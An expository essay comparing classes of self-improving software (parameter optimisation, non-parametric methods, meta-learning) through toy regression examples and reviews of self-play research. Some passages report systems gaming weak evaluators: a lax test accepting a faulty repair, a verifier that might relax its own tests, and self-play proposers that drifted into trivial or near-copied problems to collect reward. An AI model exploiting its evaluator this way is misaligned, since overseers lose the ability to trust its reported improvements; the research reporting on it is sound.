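# Classes of self-improving software: parameter optimisation, non-parametric methods and meta-learning compared

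## What changes and what stays fixed when software improves itself

Self-improving software uses its experience to change itself so that it does its work better. Examples include a spam filter that reweights words after each user complaint and a coding agent that edits the program it runs on.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the idea of self-improving software to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, and to I. J. Good's 1966 argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes back further, to the method of least squares. Gauss used this method to adjust the numbers in a formula until it predicted where astronomers would find the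 lost dwarf planet Ceres in 1801.

Gauss's method and Good's machine are opposite extremes in how much of a system can change. Least squares changes a few numbers and leaves everything else, including the method of changing them, as its inventor designed it. Good's machine could change any part of itself. Most software lies somewhere between, so it is useful to ask which parts of a particular system can change.

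### Five parts and one round

Self-improving software can be described in five parts. The first is the part that changes, which may be the numbers in a formula, a store of examples or the text of a program. The second is the update rule, which turns experience into a change. The most common rule is gradient descent, which moves each number a small step in whichever direction reduces the error. The third is the objective, the quantity that a change is meant to raise or lower. The fourth is the evaluator, which measures each proposed change and accepts or rejects it. The fifth is the evidence the update rule works from, such as data, test results or records of past attempts.

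One round of improvement then looks like this:

$$s_{t+1} = E\big(s_t,\; U(s_t, D_t; J)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the changeable part after $t$ rounds, $D_t$ is the evidence to hand, and $J$ is the objective. The update rule $U$ takes all of these and returns a candidate, a proposed new version of $s$. The evaluator $E$ compares the candidate with the old version and returns whichever one survives. In plain gradient descent $E$ does nothing, since every candidate survives, and the round shrinks to

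$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla J(\theta_t; D_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers in the formula, $\nabla J$ for the slope of the error and $\eta$ for the step size. A number that the update rule sets, such as an entry of $\theta$, is a parameter. The step size is a hyperparameter, a setting that ordinary training leaves alone.

Recent surveys describe the round in much the same way. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, divide it into generating a candidate, getting feedback on it and deciding what to retain. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, have an updater propose a set of candidates and an evaluator guide the choice among them. Their notation puts the subscript $t$ on both the updater and the evaluator, so either may change between rounds, whereas in the formula above only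 $s$ and $D$ carry it.

The objective and the evaluator should be kept separate because an evaluator can accept a program that doesn't meet the objective. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small example in which the task is to repair a function that looks up an item in a three-element list and should return a default value for any position outside the list. The specification covers the eight positions from −3 to 4. An evaluator that tests only positions 0, 2, 3 and 4 accepts a repair that fixes the upper end of the range and ignores the lower end. For position −1, the repaired function returns the last item in the list instead of the default. A self-improving program with that evaluator would keep the faulty version and build on it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines "better" as better according to some evaluator, and attributes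 every failure of self-evaluation it catalogues to this dependence on the evaluator.

### A problem to work with

A toy problem helps to pin down the remaining terms. A program has to predict a number $y$ from a number $x$. The values of $x$ fall uniformly between −1 and 1, and

$$y = x^2 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance 0.1. The program sees pairs $(x, y)$ and never the curve itself. Its objective is the expected squared error on new pairs, $R$. No predictor can push $R$ below 0.1, because even someone who knew the true curve would miss each $y$ by its noise.

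What the program can achieve above that floor depends first on its hypothesis class, the set of all functions it can express under its present design. Write $f^*$ for the best function in the class and $\hat f$ for the function that the program actually picks from its limited data. Then

$$R(\hat f) = 0.1 + \big[R(f^*) - 0.1\big] + \big[R(\hat f) - R(f^*)\big]$$

The first bracket is the approximation error, the shortfall of the best function in the class, which more data cannot remove. The second is the estimation error, the extra error from choosing a function using limited data. Because the true curve bends, a program that can only fit straight lines has approximation error however long it runs. A program that can fit any curve has no approximation error, but it will fit the noise if it is given only ten noisy pairs.

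Capacity is the richness of a hypothesis class. It is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose the functions $a + bx$ label a point by whether they are positive or negative there. They can give any two points any labels, but they cannot label three points in a row plus, minus, plus, because a straight line crosses zero only once. Their VC dimension is therefore two. Adding a term in $x^2$ allows a second crossing and raises the dimension to three. Every learner also has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favour some explanations of the data over others. The assumption that the answer is a straight line is a strong bias, and it is wrong here. The weaker assumption that nearby values of $x$ have similar values of $y$ is true.

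### Three classes, by what each holds fixed

A parametric method keeps the form of the model and the update rule fixed and changes only the values of the parameters. The model $a + bx$, for example, has two parameters whether it is fitted to ten pairs from the toy problem or ten million.

In statistics, a non-parametric method keeps its update rule fixed while the form of its model grows with the data. For example, a program might store every $(x, y)$ pair it receives and predict $y$ for a new $x$ by averaging the stored $y$ values of nearby points. As it stores more pairs, its effective number of parameters rises and it can represent finer detail, but it still stores and averages in the same way.

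Meta-learning uses experience of many tasks to improve the procedure by which the system learns new ones. The single curve $y = x^2$ is too little for this; the program needs a family of related curves of which this is one. An inner loop learns one curve. An outer loop changes how the inner loop learns. If the inner update rule $U_\varphi$ has adjustable settings $\varphi$, which might be the step size, the starting values of $\theta$ or an entire learned algorithm, then after the $k$-th task

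$$\varphi_{k+1} = V(\varphi_k, \text{results on task } k)$$

Here $V$ is the outer rule, which the designer fixes. Meta-learning still has a fixed part, but it is one level higher. The Gödel machine, a design from 2003, was an attempt to do without a fixed outer level. It is a program that may rewrite any of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

These three classes are a convenient way to order the literature, but published taxonomies divide it differently. Zhou and colleagues call an update parametric when it changes a language model's weights and non-parametric when it changes anything else. Ren and colleagues likewise apply "non-parametric" to changes in the scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around a language model. The three classes here instead rely on the statistical sense, in which a non-parametric model can grow as data accumulate.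 A neural network that gains neurons with more data is non-parametric in this sense, even though all its updates change weights. Replacing one sentence of a prompt is non-parametric in the agent literature but not in the statistical sense, because nothing has grown.

### Three questions for any class

Knowing a system's class leaves open how far the system reaches into its own improvement. Three questions get at that.

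A system is self-referential if it can write to its own update rule. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) lists which components each loop in a self-improving robot uses and which it writes to. The first loop runs while the robot carries out a task, and writes only to the robot's records. The second uses those records to change the robot's model and the software around it, but not the training procedure. The third makes the design self-referential, because it writes to the training procedure as well as to the internal verifier that accepts or rejects changes. A rewritten verifier might relax its own tests, so changes to it are judged by a further evaluator that none of the loops can change.

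A program that can modify its own update rule does not necessarily use the modified rule to make the next modification. In the meta-learning formula, the outer loop may give the inner loop a better step size, which the inner loop then uses to update $\theta$ on the next curve. But every change to $\varphi$, including the step size, still comes from the fixed rule $V$.

A program can meet the other two criteria without getting better at producing improvements with the same resources. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own source code. It modifies itself, and the rewritten compiler performs the next pass. In his illustrative figures, it gains perhaps 20 per cent in speed on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. The compiler applies its existing optimisations faster but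 never acquires new ones.

Testing this takes some care. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates behavioural improvement, where the system acts better, from procedure improvement, where the new procedure teaches better, and compares procedures only with matched learners and matched budgets. Its stricter test concerns an improver that revises itself. The same improver goes through revision twice, once with the knowledge it has gained from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen, and the better-informed successor has to beat both the frozen version and the improver it came from. A revision that changes nothing therefore fails. The design seems right to me in one respect especially

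: it measures the improver itself, where a rise in the robot's task scores could come from almost anywhere.

### Why more hardware does not count

The words "for equal resources" exclude the easiest way to speed up improvement, which is to add hardware. Suppose a program improves itself by trying random edits, and one edit in a thousand helps. On one processor it tries a thousand edits a day and finds one improvement. On ten processors it finds ten a day, but still needs a thousand trials for each. If it instead stays on one processor and learns to propose edits of which one in a hundred helps, it also finds ten a day, but needs only a hundred trials for each. The program has become better at improving itself only in the second case, though a graph of improvements per day would look the same in both.

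Yampolskiy makes the same distinction. Extra memory or a faster processor improves almost any system but does not make it better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory instead of buying more of the old type. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, differs mostly in terminology. He defines self-improvement as any change an agent makes to itself to reach its goal better, and uses "meta-improving" for an increase in the ability to improve. He lists more hardware as the simplest form of self-improvement and guesses that it could bring a gain of 100 to 1,000 times or more.

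*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a system by a curve of its performance against the work it does. More computation moves the system along its curve, while training can change the curve. Sunehag calls the gain recursive when a successor makes a comparable further improvement with less work. He uses a chess example to warn about comparing systems at a single computation budget, since one engine may play better with little computation and another may gain more from a lot. Any hint about the position must also be the same for both engines. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between deployed models that change their own state and those that only use more computation on the current question, typically with no lasting trace.

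Hardware still affects the pace of improvement. A program with ten times the processors may find a better update rule ten times sooner, but the improvement after that is due to the rule.

### Where published classifications draw the line

Yampolskiy sorts self-improving software into three levels. Self-modification changes the code without improving it, as when a computer virus disguises itself to avoid detection. Weak self-improvement tunes or adapts a program but leaves its basic algorithm mostly the same, and returns diminish once the easy gains are gone. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better" and can replace its original algorithm with a different one several times.

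His middle level includes all three classes above. It covers genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate settings under a fixed measure of fitness, and genetic programming, which evolves programs whose form can change. He also places meta-learning there, even though it changes a learning procedure, because its outer rule is fixed: one component optimises another. Ren and colleagues rate meta-learning more highly. They class Samuel's checkers program of 1959 as an advanced learning system, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed, and treat learning to learn as a real step towards self-improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose own work makes up much of that history, co-wrote the survey, but the distinction holds up regardless of his involvement.

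The surveys of 2026 mostly sort systems by what they update. Ren and colleagues divide them into those that change the model's weights and those that change the scaffold. Zhou and colleagues use nine dimensions, including who proposes a change, when it happens and what feedback determines whether it is kept. Sorting by what is updated can obscure differences in the update rule. Zhou and colleagues' scheme puts both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents under "harness code", although they differ in whether the improvement procedure is a separate, editable object. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that edits its own coding program, while in Hyperagents the part that proposes the edits can also be edited.

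Chen and colleagues add a second axis, the degree to which the loop is closed. At one end a person reviews every change; in the middle an automatic signal judges changes while people audit the outcomes; at the far end the system generates, validates and applies its changes alone. This axis describes who checks the changes, not what the system can rewrite. A fully automatic loop may run the same update rule forever, while a system that rewrites its update rule may need a person's approval each time. Chen and colleagues also note that both axes take the objective as given, so they can't classify a system that began to doubt its objective. Gong and colleagues score separately how long a change lasts, what the system may modify and how closed the loop is, and they note that the three need not rise together.

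The word "recursive" is used least consistently. In the sense that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on "seed AI", recursive self-improvement makes a system better at producing further improvements over successive rounds. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), Ye and colleagues keep to this demanding sense and distinguish it from lasting self-improvement. Gong and colleagues call development recursive once a system modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit its updates, whether or not the new procedures are better. Zhou and colleagues require only that the system keep its changes and use the changed version for later tasks and later changes. An agent that consults its old notes while writing new ones could meet that standard and still show only what Yampolskiy calls weak self-improvement.

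In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software at his top level. Chen and colleagues call recursive self-improvement "open-ended" only when a system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. They surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study the bounded kind, which relies on a fixed evaluator that the system cannot change.

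## Adjusting parameters within a fixed form

A parametric method learns by adjusting the parameters of a fixed formula. The straight line $a + bx$ has two parameters and a large language model has billions, and whatever the program learns has to be expressed in their values.

### Gradient descent on the toy problem

Suppose the program uses $a + bx$ to predict $y$ in the toy problem, starting from the arbitrary values $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. It holds $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. A step of gradient descent starts with the residuals, the amounts by which the predictions fall short of the observed values:

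$$r_i = y_i - (a + b x_i)$$

The error $J$ is the average of the squared residuals. Calculus gives its slope with respect to each parameter:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_i r_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_i r_i x_i$$

The program then moves each parameter against its slope, by the slope times the step size $\eta$:

$$a \leftarrow a + \frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_i r_i \qquad\qquad b \leftarrow b + \frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_i r_i x_i$$

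If the predictions are too low on average, the residuals add up to a positive number and $a$ rises. If they are too low mainly where $x$ is large, $b$ rises too. The program recomputes the residuals with the new values and repeats.

With unlimited data the averages settle at their expected values, and the whole run can be followed by hand. For $x$ uniform between −1 and 1, the average of $x^2$ is 1/3, the average of $x^4$ is 1/5, and the odd powers average to zero. Expanding the square gives

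$$R(a,b) = 0.1 + \tfrac{4}{45} + \left(a - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \tfrac{b^2}{3}$$

The program can influence only the last two terms, and both vanish at $a = 1/3$, $b = 0$. The best straight line is therefore flat, at the average height of the curve. With $\eta = 0.25$, each step halves the distance between $a$ and 1/3 and multiplies $b$ by 5/6. The error falls from 0.633 at the start to 0.448 after one step, 0.357 after two and 0.198 after ten. By the fiftieth step it is 0.189, where it stays. Noise accounts for 0.1 of that, and the other 4/45, about 0.089, is the approximation error of the straight line. More data or more steps will not reduce this approximation error, because it does not depend on $a$ or $b$.

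### The same search without gradients

An evolutionary search can set the same two parameters without computing a slope. The simplest version keeps one pair $(a, b)$, adds a small random number to each, measures the error of the result, and keeps whichever pair has the lower error. From $(0, 1)$, a mutation to $(0.2, 0.7)$ lowers the error from 0.633 to 0.370, so the program keeps it. If the next mutation is to $(0.1, 0.9)$, the error would rise to 0.513, so the program discards it. Genetic algorithms do the same with a population of candidates.

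Evolutionary search needs only a score, so it works even when the error has no usable slope, as with a count of right and wrong answers. It is less efficient than following a slope, because a random step among $n$ parameters has, on average, only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along the slope. That matters little with two parameters, but with a billion the fraction is about 1/30,000, which is a large part of why developers train big networks by gradient descent.

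Both methods end at the same flat line, with an error of 0.189. Gauss's least squares gets there in a single calculation, by solving for the point where the error's slopes with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both zero. All three methods belong to one class because they change only $a$ and $b$. A search that could also rewrite the formula, as programs that evolve code do, would fall outside this class.

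### Where the remaining error comes from

Real programs have limited data, which adds estimation error. For the straight line, this error is roughly $0.43/n$ once $n$ is fairly large, or about 0.004 with 100 pairs and 0.00004 with 10,000. The approximation error is 0.089 in both cases. Collecting 9,900 more pairs reduces the prediction error by about 0.004, while adding a term in $x^2$ to the formula and keeping the original 100 pairs reduces it by about 0.09. A designer has to add that term because the update rule cannot.

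Stopping the search early leaves a shortfall too. After ten steps with unlimited data, $b$ is still 0.16 and costs the program an extra 0.009. The two-part split of the error lumps this in with estimation error, but it has a different cause, and separating it helps with larger systems. If $f_n$ is the function in the class that fits the available data best, then

$$R(\hat f) - 0.1 = \underbrace{R(f^*) - 0.1}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f^*)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

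The new third term, the optimisation error, depends on the update rule and on where it started. (It can be negative, since stopping early sometimes saves a program from fitting noise.)

### When the system makes its own data

The program above waits for someone to supply pairs. Some language models now produce their own training data, and these are the hard case for the claim that parametric methods leave the improvement procedure alone. In self-training, a model attempts problems, an evaluator picks out the correct attempts, and the update rule trains the model on them. In self-play, as Chen and colleagues define it, the model also generates its own tasks or opponents. The evidence then depends on the parameters:

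$$\theta_{t+1} = U\big(\theta_t,\, D(\theta_t);\, J\big)$$

As $\theta$ changes, so does the material from which the next change comes. $U$ and $J$ remain as the designers wrote them.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example in which a single language model takes two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program to find the output. As solver, it is given part of this triple and must supply the missing output, a suitable input or the program. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise receives one minus the solver's success rate, which favours tasks that the solver rarely but sometimes solves. Gradient steps then make responses more likely if they scored above average for their role and task type. The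 researchers supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on nine coding and mathematics benchmarks not used in training. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. On tasks like those in the training loop, the smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 steps, while the other two kept improving.

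The tasks changed throughout the run, but the three task types, both reward formulas and the step size of one millionth stayed as the researchers had set them. It is also unclear how much the learned proposer contributed. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. *CompassPlay* (2026) reran the comparison on a 7-billion-parameter coding model with three random seeds. The full method averaged 56.9 per cent on coding, against 55.0 for one run that trained only the solver. On mathematics the figures were 47.7 and 48.0, so training the proposer brought no measurable gain there.

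*CompassPlay* then replaced the proposer's reward. Different tasks share the same parameters, so a gradient step on one also changes the error on others. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a proposed task and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on a set of reference problems, one small step on the proposed task lowers the reference loss by about

$$\eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

The new reward measures how closely the two gradients align, using 32 problems from an existing mathematics collection as the reference. The coding score rose to 58.4 and the mathematics score to 50.4, although the mathematics scores varied by almost three points between seeds. If the gain is real, the procedure for improvement did get better, but only because researchers changed it between runs.

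### Plateaus, and who ends them

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs of self-play. They used 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to prove them. For each unsolved statement, one copy of the model, the Conjecturer, wrote an easier related problem. A second copy, the Solver, attempted both. A third, the Guide, scored each invented problem for relevance and clarity, and the Conjecturer's reward was that score multiplied by a measure of difficulty.

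Without the Guide, more than 80 per cent of the Conjecturer's problems came to have conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original statements. The Solver could prove many of these problems but learned little useful from them. Freezing the Conjecturer prevented this drift but gave even worse results, because the Solver soon mastered everything a frozen Conjecturer could produce. With all three parts, the estimated long-run share of statements proved was 7 per cent higher than under ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains only on the original statements. The Guide's contribution was small. The estimate was 67.1 per cent with it and 65.5 per cent without it, and removing half the data points at random changes the estimate by about 1.1 percentage points.

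Here too, the fix came from people outside the loop. Bailey and colleagues read the invented problems during a long trial run, noted their faults and rewrote the Guide's instructions to give problems with those faults lower scores. They then froze the Guide, but they expect a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of stepping stone that helps will change as the Solver improves.

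Other loops level off much sooner. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, the solvers peaked within about 50 steps and gained little after the second round. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) followed a 4-billion-parameter model for six rounds and found that its scores flattened after the third. A flat curve alone doesn't show what is limiting improvement, though. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for geospatial reasoning, was close to saturation after six rounds on a fixed pool of queries, but it kept improving when its developers doubled the pool at each version, so the plateau was mostly due to a shortage of data.

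Some loops have shown no plateau so far. The average score of the vision-language model in *MM-Zero* (2026) was still rising at the fifth round, and *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) reports smooth gains with more rounds and more questions when a formal verifier checks the model's code. However, five rounds is a short run, and Bailey and colleagues noticed the Conjecturer's drift only because they trained for around 200 rounds.

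### Putting the three questions to this class

A parametric method cannot change its own update rule. In the toy problem, a step size of $\eta = 1.1$ multiplies the difference between $a$ and 1/3 by −1.2 at each step, so $a$ overshoots 1/3 and lands further away each time. A smaller $\eta$ would fix this, but gradient descent changes only $a$ and $b$, so a person or an outer program that searches over hyperparameters has to change the step size. Ren and colleagues put Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, an early neural network, in the same category as Samuel's checkers program because its learning algorithm was also fixed.

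The update rule never changes, so the same rule makes every modification. In self-play, the improved model does help to produce its successor by writing the tasks, which would count as recursive on Zhou and colleagues' loose definition. But the tasks still pass through the same reward and gradient step, and a proposer that came to write useless problems could not change the reward that led it to do so. *CompassPlay* reports this problem in its experiments with Lean. When the proposer could see the proved statement against which its problems were scored, near-copies of that statement made up 96 per cent of its eligible output by the 75th round, until the researchers added a penalty for copying.

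Gradient descent on the straight line does not get better at improving with the same resources. Its first three steps lower the error by 0.185, 0.092 and 0.054, and later steps lower it by less. A self-play proposer might get better, since the data it makes can become more useful as it trains. The best evidence is that Bailey and colleagues' trained Conjecturer led to more proofs than a frozen one. This shows a gain in one part of the improvement process, but not that each version improves its successor more efficiently than the last. Showing that would require comparing early and late Conjecturers used to train the same Solver with the same budget.

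### Does the form still bind when the network is large?

Nobody would choose a straight line for this problem, and a large network is nothing like one. Take the formula

$$a + bx + \sum_{j=1}^{9} c_j \max(0,\, x - d_j)$$

Each of the nine added terms, or hinge units, is zero up to the point $d_j$ and then rises or falls in a straight line. Together they can form any chain of ten straight segments, and one such chain approximates $y = x^2$ with an average squared error of about 0.00005. So a fixed form with only 20 parameters has almost no approximation error here. A model with billions of parameters can express far more, perhaps including other learning procedures, since networks with frozen weights already learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. On this view, a large network's form is fixed only in a technical sense, and adjusting its parameters could produce almost any desired change.

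The objection is right about what such a network can express, but the function it ends up computing also depends on its update rule. A formula with one hinge unit, $a + c\max(0, x - d)$, shows the difference. With $a = 0.25$, $c = 1.38$ and $d = 0.5$, its error is about 0.156, well below the straight line's 0.189. But if gradient descent starts from $d = 2$, the hinge outputs zero on every pair, because $x$ never exceeds 1, and the slopes for $c$ and $d$ are therefore zero. The program adjusts $a$ to 1/3 and stops at an error of 0.189. Gradient descent will not reach the better function from that start, however many pairs or steps it has. An evolutionary search with large enough mutations could reach it.

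Something similar happens in language models that learn from their own successes. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) defines a model's unsolved set as the problems on which none of $K$ sampled attempts is correct. These problems yield no positive reward, so the update rule has nothing to reinforce. If a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail more than 99 times in 100. The model can produce the correct answer, but that answer almost never enters its training data. *Steer, Don't Tell* addresses this by showing the model a reference solution, which brings in information from outside the loop.

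In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested this directly, though with only one 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it to misread two phrases in programming tasks, taking "at most 7" to mean "below 7" and counting "the k-th smallest" from zero. They then ran self-play loops in which the model attempted each task eight times and trained only on tasks it solved between one and seven times. When the answers came from running the model's own code, the first error survived because the code contained it, and the share of correct readings never rose above 0.03. When the answers came from a copy of the model without the planted errors, that share rose to between 0.23 and 0.58 after three rounds.

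The second error was harder to remove. The model made it on at least 99 per cent of samples, so even with a correct answer key almost no task had a successful attempt to learn from. In one run of six rounds the error rate barely changed, while in another, training corrected the error after a slow start. Before the error was planted, the same network had made it on only 5 per cent of samples, so its parameters could clearly be set to read the phrase correctly, but the loop had great difficulty returning them to such a setting.

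Even the successful corrections were imperfect. When asked how many numbers in a list are at most 7, the corrected model increasingly counted the next number above 7 too if 7 itself was not in the list. Its self-made tasks had covered that case only 4 times in 10,924, so training did little to discourage the mistake.

Researchers disagree about how much self-play can improve a model beyond its original abilities. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared Absolute Zero models with the models they were trained from. The trained models solved more problems when both had a few attempts, and the originals solved more when both had many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that self-play mainly makes existing solutions more likely and cannot reach any solution to which the original model gives no probability.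 This argument is weaker than it sounds because a language model ordinarily gives every string of text some probability, however small, so the practical question is whether training can raise a tiny probability to a usable one.

Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes can. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of their statements. When trained by self-play with invented stepping stones, the same 7-billion-parameter network proved almost 10 per cent of them. The comparison isn't quite even, since the self-play run made 8 million attempts in all and the ordinary run 4 million. Still, the self-play run began proving some of these statements early on, and both runs used the same form of network, so the form had not prevented those proofs.

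So the objection holds for approximation error but not for the update rule. A larger network gives gradient descent more functions to choose from, but gradient descent still cannot change the step size, the reward or the filter on training tasks. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) counts this among three ways human designers limit current systems, since training pipelines are restricted to the algorithms that researchers can discover and explore.

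## Methods whose capacity grows with the data

On the toy problem, the straight line's error levels off at 0.189 no matter how many pairs are added. A method that is non-parametric in the statistical sense gains parameters as the data grows, so its error can keep falling towards the noise floor of 0.1.

### What counts as a parameter

A program that stores examples has no list of parameters to count. Statisticians get round this by measuring how strongly each observation pulls the prediction made at its own position. In many methods the prediction at $x_i$ is a weighted sum of the observed values,

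$$\hat y_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\, y_j$$

where the weights depend only on the $x$ values. The effective number of parameters is $S_{11} + S_{22} + \dots + S_{nn}$. For a formula like $a + bx$, fitted by least squares, this sum equals the ordinary count, so a straight line scores 2 for any $n$. A method is non-parametric if the sum grows without limit as $n$ does.

Nearest-neighbour regression predicts $y$ at a new $x$ by averaging the $y$ values of the $k$ stored pairs whose $x$ values are closest. Each pair supplies $1/k$ of the prediction at its own position, so the effective number of parameters for $n$ stored pairs is $n/k$. Histogram regression, which Györfi (2013) covers as "partitioning estimates" in *Nonparametric Statistics*, divides the range of $x$ into $m$ bins and predicts the average $y$ in each. Its effective number of parameters is $m$.

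A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over whole curves. The designer chooses a kernel, a function such as $\exp(-2(x-x')^2)$ that states how closely the curve's heights at $x$ and $x'$ should agree. If $K$ is the table of kernel values between all stored points and $k(x)$ lists those between a new $x$ and each stored point, the prediction is

$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top (K + 0.1\,I)^{-1} y$$

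where 0.1 is the noise variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the program has stored a single pair, $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.3$. It predicts 0.27 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.17 at $x = 1$. It also reports its uncertainty, a variance that starts at 1 everywhere and drops to 0.09 at the stored point but only to 0.67 at $x = 1$. The effective number of parameters is the sum of $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + 0.1)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$, and it rises as stored points accumulate.

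### Stone's theorem

Storing more pairs keeps reducing the error only if $k$ grows too, but more slowly than $n$. With $k = 1$, the program copies one neighbour's noisy $y$. Its error on the toy problem settles near 0.2, twice the unavoidable amount, because the copied noise adds to the noise in the new pair. With $k = n/10$, the noise averages out, but the neighbours always cover a tenth of the range. For a prediction at $x = 1$, they lie between 0.8 and 1, where the curve's average height is 0.81 instead of 1, and more data does not correct this. With $k = \sqrt{n}$, both problems shrink as $n$ grows. A hundred pairs give 10 neighbours spread over a tenth of the range, and 10,000 pairs give 100 neighbours spread over a hundredth of it.

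Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, proved that avoiding these two faults is enough in general. Write $f(x)$ for the true average of $y$ at $x$, and $\mu$ for the distribution of $x$. As $n$ grows,

$$k \to \infty \;\text{ and }\; k/n \to 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \int |\hat f(x) - f(x)|\,\mu(dx) \to 0 \;\text{ in probability}$$

This property is called universal consistency because it holds for every distribution of $x$ and $y$ in which the average size of $y$ is finite. *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994) credits Stone with the first such result and notes that it also covers histograms. The condition is that the effective number of parameters, $n/k$, must grow without limit but more slowly than $n$.

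The difficult part of the proof concerns discontinuous curves, for which nearby points need not have similar heights. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020) sets out the argument for classification, where the neighbours vote on a label. It replaces the true curve with a continuous one that differs from it only on a set of $x$ values with probability below some small $\varepsilon$. Neighbours on the continuous curve have similar heights, so their average converges to the correct value. The stored points in the exceptional set could still distort many averages if each were a neighbour of every other point, but Stone's geometric lemma rules this out. On a line, a stored point can be among the $k$ nearest neighbours of at most $2k$ others, and in higher dimensions the limit is a larger fixed multiple of $k$.

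### How fast the bins improve

The theorem gives no speed. Histogram regression makes the speed easy to work out on the toy problem. Each bin is $2/m$ wide and predicts one height for a stretch of curve that rises or falls, which costs an average squared error of about $4/(9m^2)$. That height is also an average of about $n/m$ noisy values, so it has a variance of about $0.1m/n$. The error above the noise floor is therefore

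$$\frac{4}{9m^2} + \frac{0.1\,m}{n}$$

Adding bins reduces the first term, the approximation error, and increases the second, the estimation error. The sum is smallest when $m^3 = 80n/9$, or $m \approx 2.07\,n^{1/3}$, so the best number of bins grows as the cube root of the number of pairs. It is about 10 for 100 pairs and 45 for 10,000. With 10,000 pairs, a program that still used 10 bins would have an error of 0.0045, nearly seven times the 0.0007 it could reach with 45.

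| Error above the noise floor | 100 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 0.093 | 0.089 |
| Flat bins, best $m$ | 0.014 | 0.0007 |
| A straight line in each bin, best $m$ | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
| $a + bx + cx^2$ | 0.003 | 0.00003 |

The last row shows a parametric method whose designer happened to choose the right formula. It outperforms the bins by a factor of about five with 100 pairs and more than twenty with 10,000. A non-parametric method lacks this advantage, but its designer doesn't need to know the formula.

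The number of bins grows without human help, but the rule $m \approx 2.07\,n^{1/3}$ came from a designer who knew the noise and the steepness of the curve. A program without that information can use cross-validation, which means trying several values of $m$ and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-back pairs. This makes $m$ depend on the data, but the cross-validation procedure stays as the designer wrote it. As the third row of the table shows, fitting a short line in each bin halves the error with 100 pairs and cuts it by almost three-quarters with 10,000. The flat-bin program cannot make that switch, because it can change only the number of bins and their heights.

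So histogram regression cannot write to its own update rule, and the same averaging handles the millionth pair as the first. Nor does it get better at improving. Halving its excess error takes 2.8 times as much data every time, for half as much gain as the time before. Its advantage over the straight line is that this can continue indefinitely. (A class of $m$ bins has VC dimension $m$, so the method as a whole has infinite VC dimension, and no fixed amount of data guarantees a good fit to every possible curve.)

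### The price of extra inputs

Most real problems have many inputs. Suppose $x$ consists of $d$ independent numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1, and $y$ is the sum of their squares plus the same noise. Cutting each range into $m$ parts produces $m^d$ cells, and the error above the noise floor becomes

$$\frac{4d}{9m^2} + \frac{0.1\,m^d}{n}$$

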